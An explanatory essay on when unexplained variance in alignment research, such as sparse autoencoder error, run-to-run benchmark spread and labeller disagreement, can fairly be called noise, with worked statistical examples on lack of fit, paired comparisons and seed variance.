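# Unexplained variance in alignment research: when is it noise?

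## What is left over, and what calling it noise claims

Unexplained variance is the variation in a set of measurements that a model of those measurements does not account for. A researcher subtracts the model's prediction from each measured value, and statisticians call the remainder the residual. Researchers often call this remainder noise and focus on the part they can explain. This is particularly risky in AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to check that they do. A rare failure or a minority's objection may be exactly what the researcher is looking for, but it may also be small and irregular enough to be dismissed as noise.

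In the strict sense, noise is variation that cancels out in an average and that an investigator cannot predict from anything measurable for the purpose at hand. Signal is structure in the data that predicts or causes something the investigator cares about. Unexplained variance can contain both, and its size alone does not show how much of each is present.

### Where the remainders come from

One remainder comes from inside the network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, one list at each layer for each word or word fragment, and such a list is an activation. To read activations, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They hope that each entry, or latent, stands for one concept. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,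 write the remainder as

$$\text{SaeError}(x) = x - \text{Sae}(x),$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\text{Sae}(x)$ its reconstruction. The reconstruction counts as explained and the SAE error as unexplained. Larger dictionaries shrink the error, but Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the curve that best describes the decline levels off above zero. They guessed that the floor might come from denser structure in the activations, Gaussian noise for example. Engels and colleagues later found that a probe, a simple regression trained on activations, predicts much of the SAE error.

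Researchers meet another remainder when they test a finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the model's score is its average over them. Language models usually pick each next word partly by chance, so the same model on the same benchmark may score differently tomorrow. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. For a model $A$ answering question $x$ with seed $\varepsilon$, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of the score as

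$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big(\text{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big) + \text{E}_x\big(\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big).$$

The data variance, $\text{Var}_x(\text{E}_\varepsilon[A])$, reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The prediction variance, $\text{E}_x(\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A])$, reflects how much the result on one question changes when only the seed changes. An evaluator who wants the model's expected score on a given set of questions treats that score as explained and the variation between runs as the remainder. The size of this remainder varies a good deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and found that the agents' single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. OpenAI's GPT-6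 Astra varied much less between runs on 50 desktop-computer tasks: *cua-speedrun* (2026) lists 42 tasks that it solved fully in all five runs, six that it never solved fully, and two that it solved fully in some runs but not others.

Disagreement among people also leaves variance unexplained. To steer a chatbot toward answers that people prefer, developers show labellers two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to score every answer, and the developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores alone sets the chance of each choice. That difference counts as explained, and the gap between the chance and each labeller's actual choice is left over. A slip of attention can produce such a gap, and so can hidden context, meaning anything that shaped the choice but that nobody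 recorded, such as the labeller's profession. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) defines noise in labels as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label" and traces it to inattention, error and unclear guidelines. It counts disagreement as signal where labellers have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Majority voting, a common practice, keeps the most frequent label and discards the others, whatever their origin.

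### Dividing the remainder

The variance of $n$ measurements is their average squared distance from their mean:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \bar{y})^2.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the original measurement. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{Var}(y - \hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

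An FVU of 0.07 means the model accounts for 93% of the variance. For an activation, which is a list of numbers, one adds up the squared distances over the list before taking the average.

FVU measures only the size of the remainder, so patternless scatter and a clean curve that the model missed can have the same FVU. Repeated measurements tell them apart by splitting the remainder into pure error, which varies between exact repeats of the same measurement, and lack of fit, which the repeats share and a better model could explain.

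Suppose someone takes two readings at each of three settings, $x = 1, 2, 3$, and fits a straight line by least squares. The fitted line is $\hat{y} = 0.4 + 2x$.

| $x$ | Readings | Mean of readings | Line | Mean minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 4.9, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 6.0, 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.4 | −0.3 |

The squared distances of the six readings from their overall mean of 4.4 add up to 17.14. Their squared distances from the line add up to 1.14. The line therefore explains about 93% of the variance, and it would be easy to report that figure and put the other 7% down to noisy readings. But the two readings at each setting lie only 0.1 on either side of their own mean, so the pure error is

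$$6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06,$$

while the distances between the means and the line give a lack of fit of

$$2 \times (0.3^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2) = 1.08.$$

About 95% of the supposed noise is systematic. To check that this is more than an accident of six readings, statisticians divide each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent quantities behind it. Lack of fit has one (three means, less the two numbers that define a line) and pure error has three (six readings, less three means). The ratio is

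$$F = \frac{1.08/1}{0.06/3} = 54.$$

If the true relation were a straight line and the measurement errors were independent, normally distributed and equally spread at every setting, an $F$ this large would occur in about 1 in 200 such experiments.

The example also shows why a quick check for leftover structure can fail. The remainder is almost entirely a nonlinear function of $x$, but least squares guarantees that its correlation with $x$ is exactly zero. More data of the same kind would not help. A hundred readings at each setting would make the means more precise, but the line would still run about 0.6 below the middle mean.

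Pure error does not include every measurement error. A gauge that reads half a unit too high shifts every reading equally, so its error appears in neither sum. What looks like pure error may also have a cause, because repeated readings can differ in conditions that nobody thought to hold constant. In the table, the second reading of each pair is 0.2 higher than the first. If each pair is listed in the order the readings were taken, a model that includes the order explains the pure error completely (an instrument that drifts as it warms up would produce this pattern). Three pairs are too few to conclude that, since the second reading would be higher all three times by luck alone in one case out of eight.

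The split between pure error and lack of fit differs across the three alignment settings. An SAE and the network it reads are both fixed functions, so running the same text through them again gives the same SAE error, apart from rounding. Pure error is therefore almost zero, and by this test all SAE error is lack of fit. Anyone who calls it noise must mean something other than a failure to repeat. Run-to-run spread in a benchmark score is all pure error, because it consists entirely of differences between repeats. For labellers, the split depends on what counts as a repeat. Asking the same person again next week picks up slips and changes of mind. Asking a different person also picks up lasting differences between the two people, and if the analyst counts the second person as a repeat of the first, all of this variation goes into pure error.

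### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls unexplained variance noise may mean that it is inherently random, that nobody could predict it from the recorded data, or that it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to support one and then act as if you had shown another.

By far the strongest claim is that a remainder is random in itself, meaning that no fact, recorded or not, would have allowed a better prediction. Even a die roll hardly meets that standard. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who knew the die's starting position and every detail of its motion could predict the number. For software the claim is nearly always false, because a program's random numbers normally come from a deterministic procedure that starts from the seed. Some of the variation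 has other causes, whether or not anyone logged them. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points at temperature 0, a setting at which the model is supposed to take the most probable next word every time.

The claim that nobody could predict the remainder from the recorded data is weaker and more useful, and it is relative to the record. Let $Y$ be an outcome, $x$ the variables that the analyst has, and $Z$ a variable that the analyst lacks. Gruber and colleagues write the variance that the analyst sees as

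$$\text{Var}(Y \mid x) = \text{E}_Z\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid x, Z)\big] + \text{E}_Z\big[(\text{E}[Y \mid x, Z] - \text{E}[Y \mid x])^2\big].$$

The left-hand side is the variance that looks like noise. The right-hand side is the average variance that would remain if one knew $Z$, plus the squared shifts that $Z$ causes. Suppose half the labellers are specialists, who choose the longer of two answers 10% of the time, and half are novices, who choose it 90% of the time. If nobody records which labellers are specialists, the longer answer wins half the time and the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no choice. Within each group the variance is 0.09. The other 0.16, or 64% of the apparent noise, comes from an unrecorded difference between labellers. Gruber and colleagues name annotator identity as an omitted variable of this kind. They add that knowing $Z$ reduces the variance on average,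 but the true variance for some values of $Z$ can exceed the pooled figure, so pooling can also make a divided group seem to agree more than it does.

A failed attempt to predict the leftover variance supports this claim only for the kinds of pattern the method could have detected. For example, the correlation check on the straight line above could not have found a bend, and a record without professions could not have revealed the two groups.

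Whether the remainder matters depends on the investigator's aims. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts with a decision and a loss function, a rule that says how bad each outcome would be, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss after taking the best available action. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, uncertainty is the variance; if the loss is logarithmic, as when one has to state probabilities, it is the entropy. Two people with the same data but different decisions to make can therefore disagree about how much uncertainty they face and both be right. A run-to-run spread of two points doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between models twenty points apart, but a researcher whose new method gained two points needs to know whether the spread could account for the gain. A remainder can also matter more than its share of the variance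 suggests, because fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction of an activation by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the model's behaviour.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually use two older terms to divide up uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and can't be reduced, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks as one learns more. Noise is aleatoric in this scheme, so calling something noise amounts to advising people to stop spending money on it.

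The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty deserves some of its popularity. When labels are expensive, it helps researchers choose which examples to label. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a classifier more than labelling randomly chosen ones, while labelling examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. But treating the boundary between the two as a property of the world causes problems. Recent critics argue that it depends on what the investigator has to work with.

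How much variance counts as irreducible depends on which variables the analyst measures. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it in practice. The omitted-variable formula shows why. Once the analyst records $Z$, the 0.16 in the labelling example no longer counts as irreducible.

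What counts as irreducible also depends on the choice of model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, use almost the same example as the table above, a straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve. One school calls the misfit aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model is a line. Another disagrees because a better model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who label an uncertainty aleatoric, and so not worth reducing, may overlook a richer model or another source of data. Physicists face the same problem. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), irreducible noise in one model can be structure in a model that includes more hidden quantities.

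The least obvious dependence is on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Inputs are either $X = 0$ or $X = 1$, and there is a hidden fair coin $J$. Labels at $X = 0$ are coin flips independent of $J$, while the label at $X = 1$ equals $J$. All the training data come from $X = 0$, and the task is to predict the label at $X = 1$. More training data leaves the uncertainty about that label at one full bit, but a single labeled example at $X = 1$ removes it. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between $J$ and the label in question, counts the whole bit as epistemic. The standard definition, under which epistemic uncertainty is what more training data removes, counts none of it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the kinds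 of data one can collect.

Human labels have the same feature. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) separates two things in emotion labelling: uncertainty about how opinions are distributed, which shrinks with every extra annotator, and the spread of the opinions themselves, which persists however many annotators one adds under the same protocol. The condition that the protocol stays the same is important, because another thousand votes from the same pool, collected with the same form, resemble Young's extra examples at $X = 0$, while asking people why they voted as they did might be like looking at $X = 1$.

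*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) turns the criticism into a rule that a quantity counts as reducible only with respect to a specified resource, which may be more data, a larger class of models or better optimisation. The old distinction is still usable, because what remains irreducible is well defined once the variables, the class of models and the source of data are fixed. But the answer holds only for those choices, so readers can't check a researcher's claim that something is "noise" unless the researcher states them.

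In one case from neuroscience, researchers recorded the missing variable. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, imaged activity across the cortex of mice trained to report where a sound or a light came from. Task variables alone predicted 17.6% of the variance, which left about 83% as trial-to-trial variation, which neuroscientists often take for noise. The team had also filmed the animals and tracked movements that the task did not call for, such as whisking. These movements predicted 38.3% of the variance by themselves, and adding them to the task variables explained a further 23.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of what the task had left over. A shuffled control, which shows what result to expect if there were no signal, predicted almost nothing. Averaging over trials would not have removed the effect,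 because some of the movements came at the same moment in every trial. Similarly, in recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex, facial movements predicted about 31% of the spontaneous variance that the neurons reliably shared. Still, even the full model of Musall and colleagues explained only 41.2% of the variance. The finding also may not extend far beyond mice. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, looked for the same effect in macaque monkeys and found very little of it.

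## Measuring how much a benchmark score moves when nothing has changed

Before looking for a missing cause, as Musall and colleagues did when they filmed their mice, it helps to know how much variation there is to explain. For a benchmark score, researchers can find out by repeating the measurement without deliberately changing anything and recording how much the score moves.

What counts as changing nothing is less obvious, because a score depends on several steps. Developers train a model and choose a saved copy of it, benchmark designers choose the questions, the model samples its answers, and a grader marks them. A repeat can redo any of these steps, but it shows only variation from the steps it redoes.

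### Where the variation comes in

The choice of questions matters because a benchmark normally stands for a wider skill, and its designers could have picked other questions that tested the skill equally well. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models would get exactly the same scores on a rerun, chance in which questions were picked gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better. People can ignore this source of variation if they care only about those particular questions, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with a published question list and a set of important open problems.

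Most people who call an evaluation noisy are probably thinking of answer sampling. It is also the easiest source of variance to measure, since it only takes running the same model on the same questions with new seeds. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their coding agent runs in this way.

Training also uses random seeds, which fix a network's initial weights and often the order in which it sees the training data, so two models built from the same recipe can end up with different scores. Measuring this variation requires repeating the training. Even within one training run, the score varies from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points.

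The grader can also change the score, especially when it is another language model. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. When they regraded the same answers without showing the grading model a log of the system's own checks, some of the grades changed. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system beat a simpler one on correctness by 0.06 when the grader saw the log and trailed it by 0.01 when the grader saw only the answers. The log may not account for all of that shift, because the second grading also changed which sources the grader saw and which server ran it. The 0.06 lead was also well within its margin of error. Under answer-only grading, the system led on completeness by 0.23, and blinded human raters agreed that it was ahead.

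Hardware and software settings can also shift a score, and they are easy to change by accident between two runs that are meant to be identical.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, an evaluator runs the model $K$ times on each, and a grader marks every answer right or wrong. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model solves question $i$. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool and the answers don't influence one another, the variance of the average score is

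$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nK}.$$

The numerators are the data variance and the prediction variance from Wang's decomposition. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the prediction term, which comes from answer sampling. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

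Take 500 questions, of which the model always solves 60% and solves the other 40% a quarter of the time. Its expected score is 70%. The data variance is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.25 - 0.7)^2 = 0.135,$$

and the prediction variance is

$$0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.075.$$

In percentage points, the formula then gives:

| Runs per question | Spread of the average on the same questions | Standard error including the choice of questions |
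|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.64 |

Averaging ten runs gives a very stable score on these 500 questions, but it barely improves the estimate of performance on other questions of the same kind. An evaluator who reported the ten-run average with an error of 0.4 points would understate the uncertainty about the underlying skill by a factor of more than four. Treating the 5,000 answers as answers to 5,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.65, which is also too small, though by less.

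With right-or-wrong marking, the data variance and prediction variance always add up to $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the expected score. Here that is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the total uncertainty from questions and answers, but separating the two variances, to find out whether more runs would help, takes repeated runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests adding runs until the prediction variance divided by the number of runs, $K$, is much smaller than the data variance. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions, two runs cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

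Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make runs agree, and one of his examples shows why. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being right on each question is either 0 or 1. The runs now agree perfectly and the prediction variance is zero, but the data variance has tripled to 1/4. A single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging over runs no longer helps.

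### Clustered questions and paired models

The formula assumes independent questions, and many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text. A model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this. Let $d_i$ be the score on question $i$ minus the average score. Miller's correction then amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j,$$

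where the sum runs over all pairs of questions from the same group. It is positive when the model tends to succeed or fail on both, and close to zero when the answers within a group are unrelated. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so those questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The correction was small for another reading test, RACE-H, where the standard error went from 0.46 to 0.51.

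Most evaluators want to compare models, and here the choice of questions does less harm than the single-model figures suggest. If two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard selection pulls both scores down, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes the difference question by question and computes the standard error from those differences:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

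The covariance is large when the models find the same questions hard. In the example of 500 questions, suppose a second model also solves the easy 60% every time but solves the hard ones 35% of the time instead of 25%. Its expected score is 74%, a lead of 4 points. The standard error of that lead, in points, depends heavily on the method:

| | One run per model | Ten runs per model |
|---|---|---|
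| Unpaired | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Paired | 1.8 | 0.6 |

A 4-point lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The lead passes that test with one paired run but not with ten unpaired runs. Pairing helps especially when two models agree this closely about which questions are hard, but real comparisons gain a lot too. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test with one run each. Either pairing or averaging over runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

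A benchmark can still have too few questions to detect the difference people care about. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 969 independent questions. This assumes paired scores, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no answer-sampling noise. With 198 questions and realistic answer sampling, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect this reliably is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 points with ten.

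### Reported gains in reasoning

Skipping these calculations was especially risky in mathematical reasoning, because developers reported progress on tiny tests. AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on it with 20 seeds each and described standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure must measure something else, perhaps the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points.

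Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds on the small benchmarks. Several were versions of one small base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The base model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% in the retest.

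Hochlehnert and colleagues also point out that the gains from this kind of training fall within the range of the base model's own runs. That is a good reason to distrust a gain measured in one run, but it does not show that the gain is zero. The base model's average over ten runs varies much less than a single run, with a standard error of $4.8/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.5 points. One of the retrained models, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6. Its lead of 8.3 points is about three times the standard error of the difference between the two averages, even though 37% would not be a remarkable score for a single run of the base model. They accept DeepScaleR as a real improvement, partly because it also led by 8 points on AIME 2025.

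Another model, FastCuRL, led by 7.6 points on the 2024 problems and 4.7 on the 2025 ones. The paper attributes the smaller gain to overfitting, meaning that training fitted the model too closely to the older test. That may be right, but with only 30 questions the difference could also be luck. A score of 28.7% on 30 right-or-wrong questions has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Answer sampling alone gives a standard error of 4.8 points, so subtracting the variances leaves 6.7 points from the choice of problems. When comparing two models, pairing their results by question would reduce this remaining error, but running more seeds would not.

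Some effects were still clear on retesting. Reinforcement learning raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Math's score on the 500-question MATH500 test from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. This model had not first been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers).

### Repeating the training

Someone comparing two training methods also needs to know how much the score would change if the same method produced another model. In an early large measurement, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters, changing only the seed for the initial weights and keeping the order of the data fixed. The standard deviation of the ten models' scores, averaged over training, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions) and 2.15 points on COPA (100 questions). These models solved only 1.5% of MATH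 problems, so the figures are a poor guide to how much scores vary between current models trained the same way.

A benchmark score can be very repeatable because the models have not yet begun to learn what the benchmark tests. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, Madaan's models scored 25.9%, about what guessing would give, with a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) explains part of this small spread by noting that the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and smaller at 25%. In a panel of eight 410-million-parameter models trained with different seeds, the spread on MMLU was low even after correcting for this, because the models gave nearly the same answers whatever the seed.

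For this reason Heineman and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures noise relative to the differences a benchmark can detect. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores from the last few checkpoints of a training run, divided by their average.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on a decision that developers often face. To choose between two collections of training text, a developer trains a small model on each and hopes that the collection that produces the better small model will also produce the better large one. Using 25 collections, they counted how often small models ranked a pair in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, this rate of agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise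 ratio, but little correlation with signal or noise alone. On maths problems scored by exact match of the final answer, 150-million-parameter models agreed with the large ones on 51% of pairs, no better than chance. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer raised the ratio for billion-parameter models from 1.9 to 88.6, and the agreement to 90%. The same change doubled the ratio on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but didn't improve agreement there.

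Comparing checkpoints is an attractive way to measure noise because it requires no extra training. To test whether it could replace repeated training runs, the team trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with a large spread between late checkpoints also tended to have a large spread between initialisations ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$). This justifies using checkpoints to rank benchmarks by noisiness, but it does not show that the spreads are the same size, so a checkpoint standard deviation is a doubtful error bar for comparing training methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that if a metric is still improving late in training, some of the variation between checkpoints is real progress. That study also retrained variants of sparse autoencoders with three seeds each. On nine metrics,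 the best variant was different for each seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, left this check until late and had to give up five conclusions they had already written down. They had fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and were disappointed by the accuracy. They spent weeks treating it as a data problem and built five more training corpora before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. Three seeds gave 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The models always produced their most probable answer, so the whole spread came from training. Every accuracy effect they had measured was smaller than this 7.7-point gap.

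They describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. The ±3.4 is presumably a 95% margin, equivalent to a standard error of about 1.7. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4, about two and a half times that standard error. With only three runs, this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for two scores near 76 and one far lower. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the grader looked for, against 10% and 3% in the others. The researchers suspect an occasional failure more than ordinary variation between runs.

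Assuming 4.4 is accurate, they calculate that reliably testing their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that testing a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They could not run that many in either case. One accuracy effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models. Other properties of the models barely depended on the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

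### A small seed spread is not the whole uncertainty

A common mistake is to run a model with three seeds, get nearly identical scores, and present their standard deviation as the error bar. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tests models that interpret footage from fixed cameras. One task asks whether an event such as a collision took place. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on this task had a standard deviation of 0.31 points over three seeds, but resampling the 163 test items gave a 95% interval of ±7.64 points.

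The seeds could change almost nothing, since the model ran at temperature 0 and all three runs used the same items. Bhat and colleagues explain that seed runs leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the selection of test items, so they cannot show whether two models differ. Another model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, scored 4.7 points higher on the task, which is 15 times the seed standard deviation but well within the margin of error of either score. A paired test on the 163 items might narrow the margin enough to distinguish the models.

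The studies above show that one kind of spread is little guide to the other. All figures in the table are in points, and the last column gives standard errors, converted from 95% margins where necessary.

| Measurement | What changed between repeats | Standard deviation between repeats | Standard error from the questions in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Madaan and colleagues | Initial weights, ten models | 0.21 | 0.47 |
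| COPA, Madaan and colleagues | Initial weights, ten models | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Sampled answers, ten runs | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Greek reasoning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning seed, three models | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Event verification, Bhat and colleagues | Seed at temperature 0, three runs | 0.31 | 3.9 |

Madaan and colleagues recommend the seed figure to developers choosing between two mixtures of training data. They seem to disagree with Bhat and colleagues because the two teams have different claims in mind. If a developer only wants to know whether one mixture reliably scores higher on this set of questions, variation between training runs is the right measure. To claim that the mixture makes models better at the skill, the developer also has to account for the choice of questions. When the sources of variation are independent, their variances add.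 For one Greek model that gives $\sqrt{4.4^2 + 1.7^2} = 4.7$ points, while for event verification the seed spread makes no visible difference to the 3.9. Even the combined figure assumes the same prompt and the same trained model.

### Noise estimated without repeats

Repeats are expensive, so researchers sometimes estimate noise from a single set of runs, which can overestimate it. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) combined five changes to the design and training of a small language model, each of which could be on or off. He trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations and measured validation loss in nats. Validation loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

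These 16 results gave estimates of the overall average and 15 effects (the average effect of each change and ten interactions between pairs of changes). With as many estimates as results, nothing was left over to measure noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround, Lenth's method, which assumes that most of the effects are zero and treats their scatter as noise. It takes 1.5 times the median size of the effects, discards any effect more than 2.5 times that value, and then takes 1.5 times the median size of the rest. This gave a noise estimate of 0.0102 nats.

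He then trained every combination again with a second seed. From the differences between repeats, including a few extra runs of one combination, he estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. The two numbers are not yet comparable, because 0.0102 is the standard error of an effect and 0.0036 is the standard deviation of a single run. An effect is the difference between two averages of eight runs, so if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run, the standard error of the effect is

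$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{8} + \frac{\sigma^2}{8}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

Lenth's figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats per run, nearly six times what the repeats showed.

Most of the supposed noise came from small, reproducible effects, which the method had counted as noise because it assumes that most effects are zero. Adding extra normalisation layers, for instance, lowered the loss by 0.0190 nats with one seed and 0.0198 with the other. The first noise estimate was too large to distinguish this effect from zero, but the repeats left little doubt that it was real. Six of the ten interactions could also be distinguished from zero once Sengupta used the measured noise.

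The measured figure comes from only two seeds per combination, which give little evidence about whether some combinations are noisier than others. Models with the same seed were trained on the same data, so their errors may be related. Average loss over ten million tokens is also much smoother than a benchmark score on a few hundred questions. And because Sengupta trained only half of the combinations, each estimated interaction between two changes also includes any joint effect of the other three. The second seed has exactly the same mixture, so it can't show which changes are responsible.

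## Looking for causes in the remaining spread of evaluation results

Repeating an evaluation shows how much the score varies but not why. To find a cause, an investigator picks a condition that might be responsible, such as a time limit or a server, and checks whether the results depend on it.

### Splitting the variance by one condition

The omitted-variable formula of Gruber and colleagues also applies here. It splits the variance of the results into the average variance among runs that share a value of the condition, plus the variance between the averages for different values. If a share $w$ of the runs has one value, the rest have another, and the two averages differ by $d$, the second part is $w(1-w)d^2$. An evaluator can often control the condition, and so can check whether the variance falls when it is held fixed and whether the average moves when it is changed.

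It is worth both examining the remaining spread and changing the test conditions, because a time limit that applies equally to every run may add nothing to the spread between runs, however much it lowers scores. In that case, only changing the limit will reveal its effect.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed one condition at a time. He ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school maths problems of GSM8K and varied only the cap on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens (words or word fragments) and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. A benchmark operator who always used the short cap would have seen almost no variation between runs and a completely wrong score. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its answers hit the cap. Since only 40.8% of the answers finished, at least a tenth of all answers must have hit the cap and still been marked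 correct. Hitting the cap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't always mean the answer was marked wrong. Verma also kept one set of answers fixed and changed only the rule for finding the final number, which moved the score between 54.59% and 90.37%.

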